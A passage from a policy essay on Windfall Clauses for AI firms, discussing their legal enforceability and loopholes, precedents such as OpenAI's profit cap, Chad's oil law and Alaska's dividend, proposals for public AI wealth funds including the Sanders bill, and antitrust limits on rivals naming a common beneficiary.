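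An ordinary national tax would be a poor substitute for the donation because, as O'Keefe and colleagues note, taxes tend to do less good than the best charities. The signatory also has an interest in arguing that any tax it already has to pay is a good substitute. The contract should therefore let the distributor and representatives of the beneficiaries oppose the request, and it should restore the donation if governments later repeal the tax.

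## Whether a promise to named beneficiaries will be kept

None of these tools matters if the signatory refuses to pay. Making the promise costs a firm little, but if it comes due, the firm will owe hundreds of billions of dollars a year and have great power to resist. In the race model, the leaders furthest ahead had the most to gain from leaving the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that such a firm might defeat every legal challenge, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers.

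### The case that the promise binds

Courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. A distributor could provide consideration by agreeing to set up charitable programmes and publicise the firm's generosity. The Clause would then be an ordinary binding contract.

American courts enforce many charitable pledges, so a firm's pledge may be binding even if the distributor gives nothing in return. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, treats a pledge to charity as binding without proof that anyone relied on it. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest. Courts in California and New York require evidence that somebody acted on the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues think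 that setting up a distributor, or persuading another firm to sign, would be enough.

The firm's shareholders might still try to stop the payments. Delaware's three-year limit on such challenges starts when the directors make their decision, even if the shareholders don't know about it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year charter of seven ships that the company had agreed to in 1986, arguing that the company committed a new wrong each time it carried out the contract. The court disagreed because payments under an existing contract are obligations, not new wrongs. If a firm signed a Clause in 2027, a shareholder who first objected when the money fell due in 2045 would probably be 15 years too late.

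A shareholder who somehow got past the time limit would need an injunction, and judges weigh the harm an injunction would do to other people. When El Paso's shareholders challenged its sale to Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably win on the merits, but refused to rewrite the merger agreement at the expense of a buyer that had never accepted the new terms. A distributor with a contractual right to the windfall should get similar protection, but only if it is an innocent party. In the Revlon takeover case, the same court blocked a contract with a friendly bidder, apparently because the bidder had helped Revlon's board shut out a rival. A distributor that executives had set up to serve their own interests might look less innocent than a children's charity.

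Courts already accept promises that cost little when made and are worth an enormous amount when due. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of stock options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. When he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, they were worth more than $5.3 billion before tax. The pay was absurd judged by the later figure, but it was probably reasonable for the company Facebook was in 2005. O'Keefe and colleagues view a Windfall Clause the same way.

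### Ways around the contract

A signatory might accept that the contract is binding but still arrange to owe nothing. It could book its profits in a subsidiary or a parent company that never signed. The drafters can prevent most of this by binding the parent and counting the profits of every subsidiary. The signatory could also quickly distribute the profits to shareholders as dividends, but a company may pay dividends only from what is left after its liabilities, and a binding Clause creates a liability.

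Selling the AI system to a firm that has not signed the Clause is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the Clause would take its share and the shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer overpaid. This works when everyone can see what the system is worth, but it fails if the sale comes early, because the schedule takes nothing from small profits.

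Suppose a signatory with no other profits owns a system that has a 2% chance of earning $6 trillion in a year and will otherwise earn nothing. At 2026 levels of world output, the Clause would take about $960 billion of that. The system is therefore worth about $101 billion to the signatory's shareholders, which is 2% of what remains. A buyer not bound by the Clause would value it at $120 billion. If the two agree on $115 billion, the signatory owes nothing, because the price is below the first threshold of $124 billion. Its shareholders are $14 billion better off, and the beneficiaries have lost a claim worth $19 billion.

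A large shareholder could even arrange for the buyer to pay the signatory's shareholders directly in its own shares, letting them keep their interest in the windfall. This would probably breach the duty to perform the contract in good faith, but the distributor would have to prove that the signatory knew what it was selling.

### What a court would award

Even if the distributor proves a breach, it might recover very little. This is clearest in English law, though courts in other common-law countries calculate damages in much the same way. English judges try to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. When the loss depends on future events, they estimate the chances and scale the award accordingly, awarding nothing if they regard the chance as no more than "remote speculation".

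A developer close to a breakthrough knows far more about its chances than a judge does. Suppose it privately puts the chance of owing $500 billion at 50%, so keeping the promise would cost it $250 billion on average. A judge who puts the chance at 2% would award the distributor $10 billion for a breach. The developer would then do better to break the contract and pay damages, which economists call efficient breach.

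The problem largely disappears once the profits have arrived, because the distributor can sue for a known sum and nobody has to estimate the chance of a windfall. The dangerous period is just before the windfall, when insiders can see it coming but outsiders can't. NVIDIA's recent profits make windfalls less speculative than they were in 2020, but a judge would still have to decide whether this particular firm was about to earn one.

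The distributor could instead ask the judge for specific performance, an order that the firm keep its promise. English judges may refuse if they think money would be adequate compensation, and they will refuse if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise. They also will not make a firm break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a contract to sell the system to such a buyer can put it beyond the beneficiaries' reach.

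Careful drafting can repair some of this.

| Term in the contract | How it would help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor takes on real duties | A judge can at least consider ordering the firm to perform | The judge may still think money is adequate |
| Named experts value any loss | The award no longer depends on a sceptical judge | The firm will push for sceptical experts, and it knows more than they do |
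| Both sides agree that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | The firm cannot argue the opposite later | A judge may strike the term out as a penalty |
| Both sides agree that a judge should order performance | The term may deter a breach or sway an undecided judge | English judges dislike limits on their discretion |
| The firm owes a special class of shares instead of cash | Judges more readily order the transfer of something unique | Ordinary listed shares would not do, because anyone can buy them |
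| The firm regularly discloses its progress | A breach becomes easier to prove | Few firms would accept the monitoring |

The special shares look the most useful because they avoid the guess about future profits. The distributor would ask for the shares themselves, and their value would follow the firm's success. The agreed statement about speculation is probably the weakest, because a judge who doubts that the windfall will ever come would think it extravagant to award billions of pounds in damages for a breach that may have caused no loss.

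### Whether names make enforcement easier

The distributor can sue whether or not the contract names the final beneficiaries. Naming them matters when the distributor will not sue, for instance because the firm's executives chose the distributor's trustees.

Beneficiaries fixed in advance may be able to enforce the promise themselves, a legal advantage that has no equivalent when management chooses. A 1999 English statute lets outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, as long as the contract identifies them by name, class or description. They need not exist when the parties sign. "Every adult alive in 2045" could meet that test, but "whatever good causes the managers select" could not. Once the beneficiaries accept the promise, or rely on it in a way the firm could have foreseen, the parties generally cannot cancel it without the beneficiaries' consent unless the contract allows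 it. American law similarly distinguishes people a contract is meant to benefit from people who merely happen to gain from it.

Naming beneficiaries in advance helps most when the group is small. A hospital that expects $1 billion a year has lawyers, and it can show a judge the wards it started building because of the pledge. Someone with an equal share of a worldwide payment expects about $61 and has no such evidence. Naming beneficiaries also does not affect the size of the award. If the firm has sold its system before the windfall, a judge would be as sceptical of the hospital's claim as of the distributor's.

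Nobody has yet tested a Windfall Clause in court, but three other promises about uncertain fortunes have come under strain.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI introduced its cap on investors' returns in 2019, when it stopped being purely a non-profit. The first round of investors could receive at most a hundred times what they had invested. Because everything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit, the arrangement was close to Bostrom's version of the windfall clause.

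The non-profit had the right to the excess profits and also controlled the company, so it took part in every decision about whether to keep that right. In October 2025 it gave up the right in exchange for a 26% stake and the chance of more shares later.

To illustrate what the exchange did, suppose the caps of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The real total is not public, and the example leaves out the extra shares and any later dilution of the stake.

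| Total value OpenAI eventually creates for its owners | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The exchange leaves the non-profit much better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success but much worse off if it earns unprecedented profits. It therefore removed most of the protection in the outcomes the cap was meant for. A Windfall Clause, by contrast, takes almost nothing from ordinary profits but a large share of extreme ones.

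What the non-profit gained is real, though. Its shares have a value now, and it can sell or borrow against them without waiting for a windfall. Taylor described them as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The non-profit also kept its power to appoint the company's board, which Microsoft's slightly larger stake of 27% does not carry, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

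Sam Altman defended removing OpenAI's profit caps in a letter to employees in May 2025, arguing that they had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If he is right, profits may never reach the caps, and the non-profit gave up little. But investors would then also have lost little by keeping the caps, and they evidently preferred a company without them. They may have partly disliked the complicated terms, but their preference also suggests that they saw a chance of returns above the caps. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees and others signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. They counted the loss of the caps among its harms.

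Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission and enriching its leaders. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to give the OpenAI Foundation up to $150 billion if he had won. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had donated without conditions and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce".

Jurors in Musk's suit against OpenAI heard three weeks of testimony but never ruled on his allegations because they stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, Fortune (2026)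 reported. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026).

A time limit that stops shareholders from challenging a Windfall Clause late can therefore also stop people from suing to make a firm keep a promise. The risk is greatest when a firm weakens its promise in small steps, because each step may seem too minor to sue over until the deadline has passed. A contract with definite yearly payments is safer, since a court will usually treat each missed payment as a new breach with its own deadline. OpenAI's defence also shows the value of writing the conditions down. A donor who relied on a general mission had to argue about whether any trust existed. A signed Clause with a named recipient would settle that question.

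### Chad's oil law

Chad promised fixed percentages of its oil money before it had any. The World Bank supported a pipeline, costing about $4 billion, to carry oil from southern Chad through Cameroon to the Atlantic. In return, the Bank required a law, which Chad adopted in January 1999, when oil sold for about $11 a barrel. The law divided the royalties and dividends from the first three oil fields among fixed purposes. Oil companies paid the money into an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

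Oil began to flow in 2003. By the end of 2005, the price was close to $60 a barrel, the government was short of cash, and rebels were gathering in the east. Parliament voted to change the shares, and the revised law took effect in January 2006.

| Recipient | Share under the 1999 law | Share after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Priority sectors, such as health, education and roads | 72% | 65%, with security added to the list |
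| Future generations | 10% | None |
| The oil-producing region | 4.5% | 5% |
| General budget | 13.5% | 30% |

Future Chadians had no members of parliament or lawyers to object for them, and they lost their entire share when the government closed their fund. The producing region, where discontent could have disrupted the oil fields, received a slightly larger share. The priority sectors kept most of their share on paper, but the government could now count spending on soldiers and police as priority spending.

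The World Bank suspended its loans, which also blocked the London account. Chad threatened to shut down oil production. Chad and the Bank settled in July 2006. The government agreed to spend 70% of its budget on programmes to reduce poverty, but the revised law stayed in force. Two years later the Bank concluded that Chad had not kept the new promise either. In September 2008 Chad repaid the roughly $66 million it still owed for the pipeline, and the Bank withdrew from the project.

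The Bank had most of its power over the government before the pipeline was built. Afterwards it could threaten to withhold modest loans, but the government was collecting more than a billion dollars a year from oil. A signatory would be in a position similar to the government's, because it may need goodwill, recruits and friendly regulators much less when it has to pay than when it signed.

The law also left out, from the start, the taxes that oil companies paid on their profits and oil from later fields, so the government could have spent a growing share of the money freely without breaking any rule. A Windfall Clause that defined profits narrowly would create the same loophole.

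### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's promise has lasted much longer, although the state no longer follows the formula behind it. Since 1976 the state constitution has required Alaska to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund, and legislators may not spend the principal. But the dividend depends on an ordinary statute. Its formula adds up the fund's income over five years, takes 21% of the total and sets aside half of that for residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year, $2.1 billion would go to dividends, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people.

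Alaska more or less followed its dividend formula from the 1980s until 2016. That year, with oil prices down and a budget deficit of several billion dollars, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the state in 2017. The constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, and the court held that the exception for the Permanent Fund did not extend to dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the money each year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula. Legislators have bargained over the amount every year since.

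| Year | Dividend paid | Approximate dividend under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,050 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | $3,000 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including energy relief | $4,200 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 |

In 2025 the full dividend would have cost Alaska well over $1.5 billion more than it paid. Legislators had to choose between a smaller dividend, deep cuts to schools and other services, and new taxes. Paying for schools is a better reason than greed to break a promise, but residents who had counted on $3,800 were just as disappointed. Mike Dunleavy won the 2018 election for governor partly by promising full dividends, but he could not persuade legislators to pay them.

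Even so, Alaska's legislature has never abolished the dividend. Families know what they received last year, and a politician who proposed paying nothing would face complaints from voters. Naming a large group gave the promise political protection that the beneficiaries could not get in court. A firm's executives do not face election, so worldwide beneficiaries would have much less of this protection, especially those outside the firm's home country.

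### What held and what gave way

In all three cases the party that owed the money could change the terms, or help to change them. Chad's parliament and Alaska's legislature did so through ordinary legislation. OpenAI needed the consent of its non-profit, whose board had a say on both sides of the bargain. A signatory to a Windfall Clause cannot amend the contract alone, which is an improvement on an oil law only if the distributor's trustees are independent of the firm.

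The exact wording of the formulas made less difference than one might expect. Alaska's was clear to the cent and Chad's to the half percent, yet both governments set lower figures when a budget crisis came. Clear terms made the departure obvious to everyone, but nobody outside the government could force it to pay what the formula required.

Money that had already been transferred was safer than money that was only promised, if it had strong legal protection. Alaska's constitution still protects the principal of the Permanent Fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, while the dividend, which is set by statute, has shrunk. The OpenAI Foundation owns its shares outright, even if promises about future profits are broken. Chad's fund for future generations also held money already, but a simple vote was enough to close it.

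O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to strengthen the distributor before the windfall comes. The contract could name courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing judgments, and make the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. If the signatory's AI gives it an advantage in litigation, the contract could give the distributor the right to use the same system. The distributor could also own part of the signatory. These measures assume that courts still work when one firm is that rich, which no contract can guarantee.

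Fewer firms would agree to ownership, because an obligation that starts at once costs a firm more than one that will probably never fall due. A cheaper version is a bond that turns into shares only if the firm earns windfall profits. The firm gives up little on signing, and the distributor has a definite asset to defend if the executives later try to sell the business. The distributor would still depend on a judge to enforce the conversion, but ordering a company to issue shares it had promised is a more familiar task for a judge than putting a price on a lost share of the world economy.

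## Arrangements that fix some choices and leave others open

In 2026 several American politicians and AI companies proposed handing over company shares now instead of relying on a promise about future profits. These plans are closer to taxes or gifts than to a Windfall Clause, because they would take effect whether or not a windfall came. But they require the same choices about who benefits, how much each beneficiary gets, and who decides anything left open.

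### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million in annual sales from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. These would include NVIDIA as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the tax would still raise money if most of the profits went to suppliers.

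Each company would issue new shares until the public owned half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor's 2% stake would become 1%. The public would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders whose shares carry extra votes would also lose half their voting power. A company that also ran other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

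The shares would go into a national fund. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and that a 5% yearly payout could initially give everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on things like health care, education and housing, but it does not guarantee payments of that size.

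Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, and paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would use nearly all of it. Until the fund grew, money for schools or clinics would have to come out of the cheques. The bill fixes who benefits but lets Congress decide how the money is divided and most of what it is for. Alaska's legislators make a similar choice each year about their state's dividend, and they have often cut it.

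The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell its shares. If the fund relied on dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because half would go to their other shareholders. That is about three times what NVIDIA earned after tax in its latest four quarters, and some AI developers are still losing money. The first $1,000 payment might be delayed unless the fund chose to sell some shares.

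#### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's approval, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the speaker of the House. At most four members could belong to the same party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in the AI companies, and could not work for them for five years after leaving the commission.

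The commission would have half of the votes at every company and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit without being held liable. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter, but a shareholder or worker who thought a director had misjudged public safety would still have little chance of winning in court.

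Sanders said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". An owner with half of every competitor would have an unusually good reason to slow AI down, because it would gain little from one company beating another. But the bill forbids the commission to vote its shares in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies. The commission could probably oppose a reckless release at one company. Its ability to make all of them delay their releases together is much less certain, although a joint delay would do the most to stop a race.

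The financial effect on the race is clearer. Musk's claim on SpaceX's AI profits would halve, and the public's half would go to the same people whichever American company won. A common beneficiary in a Windfall Clause has the same effect, but Congress would impose the tax on every large American firm at once. Chinese developers would not pay it, so it would not directly make losing to them less bad.

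#### Objections and replies

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. He points out that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them and may have to prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) warns that the government would gain major control over the companies and a motive to make sure they never fail.

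The bill partly answers Kimball by forbidding the commission to use the fund's money to rescue a failing company. But Congress could still pay for a rescue from ordinary taxes, and voters who expected a yearly cheque might want it to. DeHaven's objection is harder to answer. A safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion, and the same government would have to decide whether to impose it.

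Digital Today reported that the investor Mark Cuban asked who would manage the stakes for the public, and how much the stakes would help taxpayers when AI companies still need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. A shareholder who invests no new money usually owns a smaller part of the company each time it sells new shares. The bill prevents this by making companies give the fund as many new shares as they issue to investors or employees.

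Keeping the fund's share at half when new investors buy in protects the public but makes raising money much more expensive. Suppose the fund owns half of a company that raises $100 billion from new investors. The fund would own half of the enlarged company without contributing, so the earlier private shareholders would lose about $50 billion. The higher cost of raising money might slow a dangerous race, but it would also discourage investment in harmless uses of AI, and foreign rivals would not bear it.

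Critics also dispute the comparison with oil. DeHaven notes that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that technology companies are very different from the industries behind most such funds. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's books, songs, research and computer code. This is a fair argument for sharing some of the gains, but it does not justify setting the public's share at 50% rather than 10% or 80%.

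Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but if the fund lost half its value, a $1,000 payment would fall to about $500, perhaps when many people had just lost their jobs.

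In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. According to Ma (2026), David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, opposes the bill but acknowledged that the proposal resonates with conservatives.

The bill, S. 4825, has not moved in Congress, however. Sanders is its only sponsor, and the last action was its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). In June, Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), but the bill will expire when the present Congress ends in early January. Sanders would have to reintroduce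 it, and Trump could veto it.

### What the companies and the White House have proposed

The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of a fund or of government cheques, but their own proposals are much looser. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI. Its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the set of ideas that includes the fund "intentionally early and exploratory". As quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the proposal says returns "could be distributed directly to citizens", and that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the money comes from.

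OpenAI's fund would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. This would spread the risk, and the fund would still benefit if the profits went to, say, drug companies that use AI rather than to AI developers. The fund's description covers who would get the returns but not who would vote the shares.

Altman was more specific in private. Semafor reported that in 2025 he offered to give the Trump administration shares in OpenAI, and imagined a mixture of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the possible gift at 1% to 5% of the company. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a July Financial Times report that Altman had raised the idea of 5% from every leading AI company.

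If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% instead of 50%, a yearly payout of 5% would come to about $100 per American. The smaller contribution would reduce the winner's prize by only a twentieth, so it would hardly affect the race. But because every company would give to the same recipients, Americans would have no reason to want one company to beat another.

In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their trouble making a profit. If so, giving away the shares would partly be rent-seeking, much like a corporate donation to a politician's favourite charity. A company might think it reasonable to give up 5% of its shares if the government then wants those shares to rise.

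#### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic suggested national sovereign wealth funds, but listed them among ideas that do not necessarily represent its own positions. Its chief executive, Amodei, prefers other methods. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes long-term income support for much of the workforce if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for it. The paper also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own.

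None of this requires the government to own or control AI companies. Amodei worries that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. A commission with half the votes at every large AI company would be a strong check on the companies, but people who share his worry would also want a check on the commission.

Anthropic's economic framework, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the policy response to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, more people would get capital accounts, which could hold stakes in AI companies as well as the index funds they are limited to now. At around 10%, the priority would be larger unemployment benefits. At unprecedented levels, basic income, sovereign wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity would be options.

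Anthropic's framework resembles a contract that names different beneficiaries for different outcomes. This saves money if the disaster never comes, but unemployment figures could miss much of the harm. For example, people might keep their jobs on far lower wages, so Anthropic wants governments to track pay and labour's share of national income too. The framework is least definite about the case that most resembles a windfall, where Anthropic says it is less certain what the right answers would be.

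#### The Trump administration

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that a small public stake in AI companies would be almost "a partnership with the American public" and would "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His advisers had different recipients in mind. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported giving Americans a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash.

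The two advisers' plans could differ greatly even if they cost the companies the same amount. Shares in a child's account belong to that child, so a later Congress would find it harder to take them back than to cut a dividend. But adults who lost their jobs to AI would get nothing directly from these accounts. A sovereign wealth fund could help those adults, or anyone else, but only if the politicians in charge decided to. No such fund exists yet, and DeHaven argues that the president cannot create one by executive order.

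| Proposal | Who benefits | What remains open | Who controls the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | People in the United States | The split between cash and public services | A commission of seven |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | American citizens | How much companies give and how the fund pays out | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's framework | American workers, and possibly everyone in the country | What to do if unemployment is unprecedented | Mostly private owners |
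| Bessent's preference | Children with Trump Accounts | The size of the stake | Unsettled, though the accounts would own the shares |
| Lutnick's preference | Unsettled | Nearly everything | A type of sovereign wealth fund |

### Americans only

All of these plans start with the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Sanders's bill is the hardest to reconcile with its own reasoning. Its findings state that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that AI's wealth must benefit humanity, yet the payments would go only to people in the United States. Under that argument, a Nigerian novelist whose books helped train a model has the same claim as a novelist in Vermont. The fund's $350 billion a year would come to about $44 per person if it were divided among everyone alive.

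Starting with one country has practical advantages. Congress can tax American companies, and American voters would defend payments to themselves more strongly than payments to people in other countries. But most countries have no large AI companies to tax, so they could not simply copy the plan.

OpenAI's paper focuses mostly on the US but says the solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits and help developing countries, mainly through trade, common rules for approving medicines, and cooperation on economic policy. He wants the coalition to grow, ideally to include the whole world, but membership would not give people a right to a share of the profits, and those in countries outside it might wait a long time for the benefits.

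A national fund could reserve a fixed percentage of its payout for people abroad. If that were a tenth, each American would get about $100 less a year, and $35 billion would be available for people in much poorer countries. A private Windfall Clause can go further because it doesn't depend on the votes of one country's taxpayers. This is one of the best remaining reasons to want a private promise even if Congress eventually creates a fund.

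### Mixed designs for private firms

A firm could combine several ways of limiting its managers' discretion. Four are especially useful, and they work best together.

#### One distributor for every firm

If all the firms pay the same distributor, the same people choose the grants no matter which firm wins. But this reduces the incentive to race only if winning does not give a firm more influence over the distributor.

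Suppose five firms each pledge half of their profits, and each holds a fifth of the votes on the distributor's board. A founder owns 10% of one firm, casts its votes, and values directing a donated dollar at 50 cents. If the firm wins the race, the founder gains the equivalent of 5% of the winner's profits as an owner and another 5% as a voter. If it loses, the founder keeps the vote and still gains 5%. The incentive to race is the difference, 5% of profits, compared with 10% without a pledge. If votes were instead proportional to contributions, the winner would control the whole board and the incentive would be 30%, the same as under management discretion.

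The firms should therefore decide who will hold the board seats before any of them is far ahead, and give most of the seats to outsiders. The drawback is that a single captured or incompetent board could waste the whole windfall.

#### Equal payments first, grants with the rest

The contract could reserve part of the money for equal payments and leave the rest for grants. If a firm owed $488 billion and reserved half, everyone in the world would get about $30, and $244 billion would remain for grants. The theory of contests predicts that ten equal claimants would spend about $220 billion trying to win those grants, compared with $439 billion if all the money were left for grants.

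This protection reduces how much good the money does. If the grants do twice as much good per dollar as cash for the very poor, and cash for everyone does 19% as much as cash for the very poor, then dividing the money this way does about 55% as much good as spending it all on grants. Limiting the cash to the very poor raises this to 75%.

The fixed half also works as insurance. If the grant-makers wasted three quarters of their money, reserving half for the very poor would do 50% more good than giving the grant-makers everything. A signatory would want a larger fixed share the less it trusted its distributor and the more it expected executives or governments to interfere.

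#### Non-voting shares given early

Shares that a distributor already owns are safer than a promise of future profits. A firm can give away non-voting shares without giving up control, and its investors may object less. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund does not yet offer the safety of separate ownership, because Anthropic still owns the fund that holds the shares.

A small early gift of shares becomes a smaller percentage of the firm as the firm sells new shares. If a firm gives 5% to a distributor and then sells new investors a fifth of the enlarged company three times, the distributor is left with about 2.6%. The firm could promise to top up the gift, as Sanders's bill would require, but later investors would demand a lower price for their shares.

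A distributor without votes also cannot stop managers from withholding dividends or selling the AI system cheaply to a friendly buyer. The contract should at least entitle the distributor to the same dividends and sale price per share as other shareholders, and let it veto changes to those rights.

A 5% stake does little to slow a race, since it reduces the race incentive of a founder with 10% only from 10 to 9.5. A firm could therefore combine the stake with a Clause, giving shares now so that the distributor has some secure income and relying on the Clause for the extreme case. Pooling the same percentage from every firm would keep the recipients from wanting one particular firm to win.

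#### A panel that chooses later

The independence of a panel that chooses beneficiaries after the windfall depends heavily on when its members take office. The Sanders bill gives commissioners five-year terms but does not stagger them, so most terms might start and end together, and a single president could replace nearly everyone at once. A nine-member panel with staggered nine-year terms would change one member a year. Someone who gained control of the appointments would normally need five years to appoint a majority, and other people might notice before then.

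If the aim is to slow the race, all firms should share one panel, because a firm's own panel might be honest but still favour causes that a rival hates.

### Whether rivals may agree on a common beneficiary

Most of these designs work better if competing firms adopt the same terms, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. American courts are strictest about agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. An agreement about which charity receives a share of each firm's profits does none of these things on its face. The firms could still compete for customers, set their own prices and decide how fast to develop their systems.

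An agreement among AI firms to name a common beneficiary is legally risky if its purpose is to reduce competition. In *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two Tucson newspapers that had, among other things, pooled their profits, partly because pooling reduced their incentive to compete. The AI firms would differ in an important way, because they would not receive each other's profits. But if they announced that they had signed in order to race less, they would give a plaintiff the best evidence against them.

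The risk is already real. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, also reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

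These are allegations, and public statements may turn out to be poor evidence of an agreement. A shared Windfall Clause would make the agreement easier to prove, because the firms would have signed a contract. Harm would be harder to prove, because a subscriber would have to show how a promise to donate profits raised prices or made the product worse. The firms would have a better defence if the contract left each of them free to compete as hard as it liked and they shared no research plans, prices or release dates while negotiating it.

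A formal exemption would remove more of the doubt, but most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already tell firms whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe to it. Such guidance would help, but it would not stop chatbot subscribers from suing or bind authorities in other countries.

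The firms could instead avoid negotiating with each other. An independent distributor could publish a standard contract, and each firm could decide separately whether to sign. This is safer, but it conflicts with a useful feature of the race model, which is that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed. That condition makes each firm's promise depend on the others, which looks much more like an agreement among rivals. Without it, each firm may worry about being the only one to sign.

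A law requiring the same payment from every firm would solve both problems, because Congress can impose terms that competitors might not be free to negotiate. The government would then have much more influence over who benefits, and the beneficiaries would probably live in one country.

### Comparing the arrangements

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are judgements, and a reasonable person could change many of them by a point. A high score for rent-seeking means an arrangement attracts little of it. Flexibility measures how easily the money can go to a better use later, not how likely the people in charge are to choose one. The scores for race incentives assume that a Clause commits a firm to donating half its profits, and they cover only competition between American firms.

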